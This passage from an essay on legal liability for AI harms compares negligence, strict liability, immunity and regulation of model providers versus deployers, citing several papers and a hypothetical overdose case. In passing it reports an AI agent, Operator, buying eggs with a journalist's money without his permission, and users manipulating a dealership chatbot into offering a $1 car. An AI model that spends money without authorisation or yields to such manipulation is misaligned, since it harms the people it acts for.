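Courts could replace control with Shavell's principle as the legal test and ask which company could have avoided the injury at the lowest cost. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes two incidents for which the answer seems to differ. In December 2023, users persuaded a Chevrolet dealership's ChatGPT-powered chatbot to offer them a Tahoe worth about $70,000 for $1. The dealership had barely adapted the chatbot to selling cars, and a simple rule against agreeing to prices would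 probably have been the cheapest fix. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission. OpenAI had built safeguards against this kind of purchase, and only OpenAI could repair them.

The cheapest solution can also depend on how many businesses use the model. Suppose correcting a model's advice on missed doses costs the provider $300,000, while building a reliable check costs each pharmacy business $10,000. For ten pharmacy businesses, separate checks are cheaper, at $100,000 in total. For a hundred, they would cost $1 million, so the provider's correction is cheaper. A jury hearing one man's claim would find this hard to judge, because it would need to know about the provider's other customers.

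An all-or-nothing version of the test would also repeat the mistake that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns about. If the provider always paid for wrong doses because it could prevent them most cheaply, the chain would have no financial reason to keep its drug interaction list up to date.

Ordinary negligence law comes close to a solution. American judges have long compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and each company pays only if it failed to take a precaution worth its cost. In the example, $6,000 of monitoring prevents $10,000 of harm, so a court could find the provider careless for not monitoring. If the provider then had to bear the whole loss, doing nothing would cost it an average of $20,000 a year, while monitoring properly would cost it only $6,000, because it would no longer be careless. It would have a much stronger reason to monitor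 than under a rule that punished it for becoming involved.

However, courts often use control to decide whether a company owed a duty of care at all, as in the Massage Heights case. A negligence rule would therefore still discourage providers from monitoring unless courts based a provider's duty on what it could reasonably do, including steps it had chosen not to take.

Herbosch thinks existing tort law can handle most AI cases with specific adjustments, since AI mostly resembles traditional products. He compares proving what caused an injury in these cases to medical malpractice, where courts have long dealt with patients who might not have recovered even with proper treatment. The comparison helps the father, whose doctor could testify about what three tablets would do, but it doesn't help him show why the model recommended them.

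### Strict liability for a defective model

Under strict product liability, the father would not have to prove that anyone was careless. In a 1944 California case, *Escola*, Justice Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public through its prices. Nguyen and colleagues think this reasoning applies to most companies that train and deploy AI. A provider with millions of users can spread a $2 million loss more easily than the father can.

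Herbosch suggests, more specifically, treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like the bad weld on the kettle. The provider would then have to pay even if it had chosen its data carefully. But lawyers would argue about what makes data inadequate, and a model trained on excellent data can still make up a dose. Haykel notes that American courts have usually treated standalone software as a service rather than a product, so the father might not get to argue that the data was defective.

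Strict liability removes the provider's reason not to monitor, because it has to pay for the harm either way. A contract can undo much of that effect. If the chain has promised to cover the provider's losses and can afford to, the provider again saves $6,000 by not monitoring, and the chain has to negotiate for monitoring. Making only the provider strictly liable would also leave the chain free to write careless prompts, unless the father could still sue the chain for negligence.

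Haykel compares liability with two other policies. A legislature could give companies immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and public disclosure, or it could set up a no-fault fund to compensate victims without deciding who was to blame. The fund would suit the father best, since he might be paid in months rather than years. But it would do little to prevent further injuries unless companies with worse safety records had to contribute more. Immunity would give providers a reason to accept audits, but the father would bear his own losses if an audited model still hurt him.

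### Limiting what deployers may change

Regulators could act before anyone is injured by requiring providers to prevent dangerous changes to their models. Williams and colleagues expect such rules to be necessary. A provider might have to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, or restrict the changes it allows. Regulating the provider is simpler than supervising thousands of deployers, many of them small, and leading providers have the money and expertise to comply.

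But a provider worried about penalties might also forbid useful changes. A ban on fine-tuning for medical advice would have stopped the chain from weakening its assistant's question about kidneys, but it would also stop a hospital from making a safer model. A regulator might also be unable to act directly against a dangerous deployer if the provider's safeguards failed. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend voluntary guidance for both kinds of company, rules for providers, and direct rules for deployers that can still create unacceptable risks. Their article focuses on the EU and the UK and assumes that governments there will regulate the original developers.

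A second formal model supports placing duties on both providers and the businesses that configure their models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) considers a company that creates a general-purpose AI model and specialists that adapt it. The companies first agree how to share the revenue. The creator then invests in safety and performance, and each specialist adds to the creator's work. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the creator, the specialists or both.

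A weak safety minimum that applies only to the specialists can make the final product less safe. The creator knows that the specialists will have to reach the minimum, so it spends less on safety and leaves the work to them. In one example with three specialists, a minimum of 1.2 (on the model's abstract scale of safety) reduced the final safety level in two of the three fields. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the creator raised safety above the unregulated level without reducing performance. With suitable minimums, both the creator and the specialists could make more money, because each side could rely on the other to do its part.

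The backfiring effect doesn't appear in Tsoy's model, where a minimum requirement for the businesses never reduces the provider's investment, though a very strict one may lead businesses to stop using AI. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of safety costs, competition and bargaining. Regulating only the businesses could therefore plausibly backfire, but whether it would depends on details that nobody has measured in the real market.

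Both models also assume that regulators can measure safety and enforce the minimum. That is realistic for some hosted AI models, since the provider can test a fine-tuned version before letting customers use it. It is much less realistic for published weights, which a deployer can alter in private. For open-weight models, a duty to limit risky changes has to take effect before release, while the provider can still withhold the weights.
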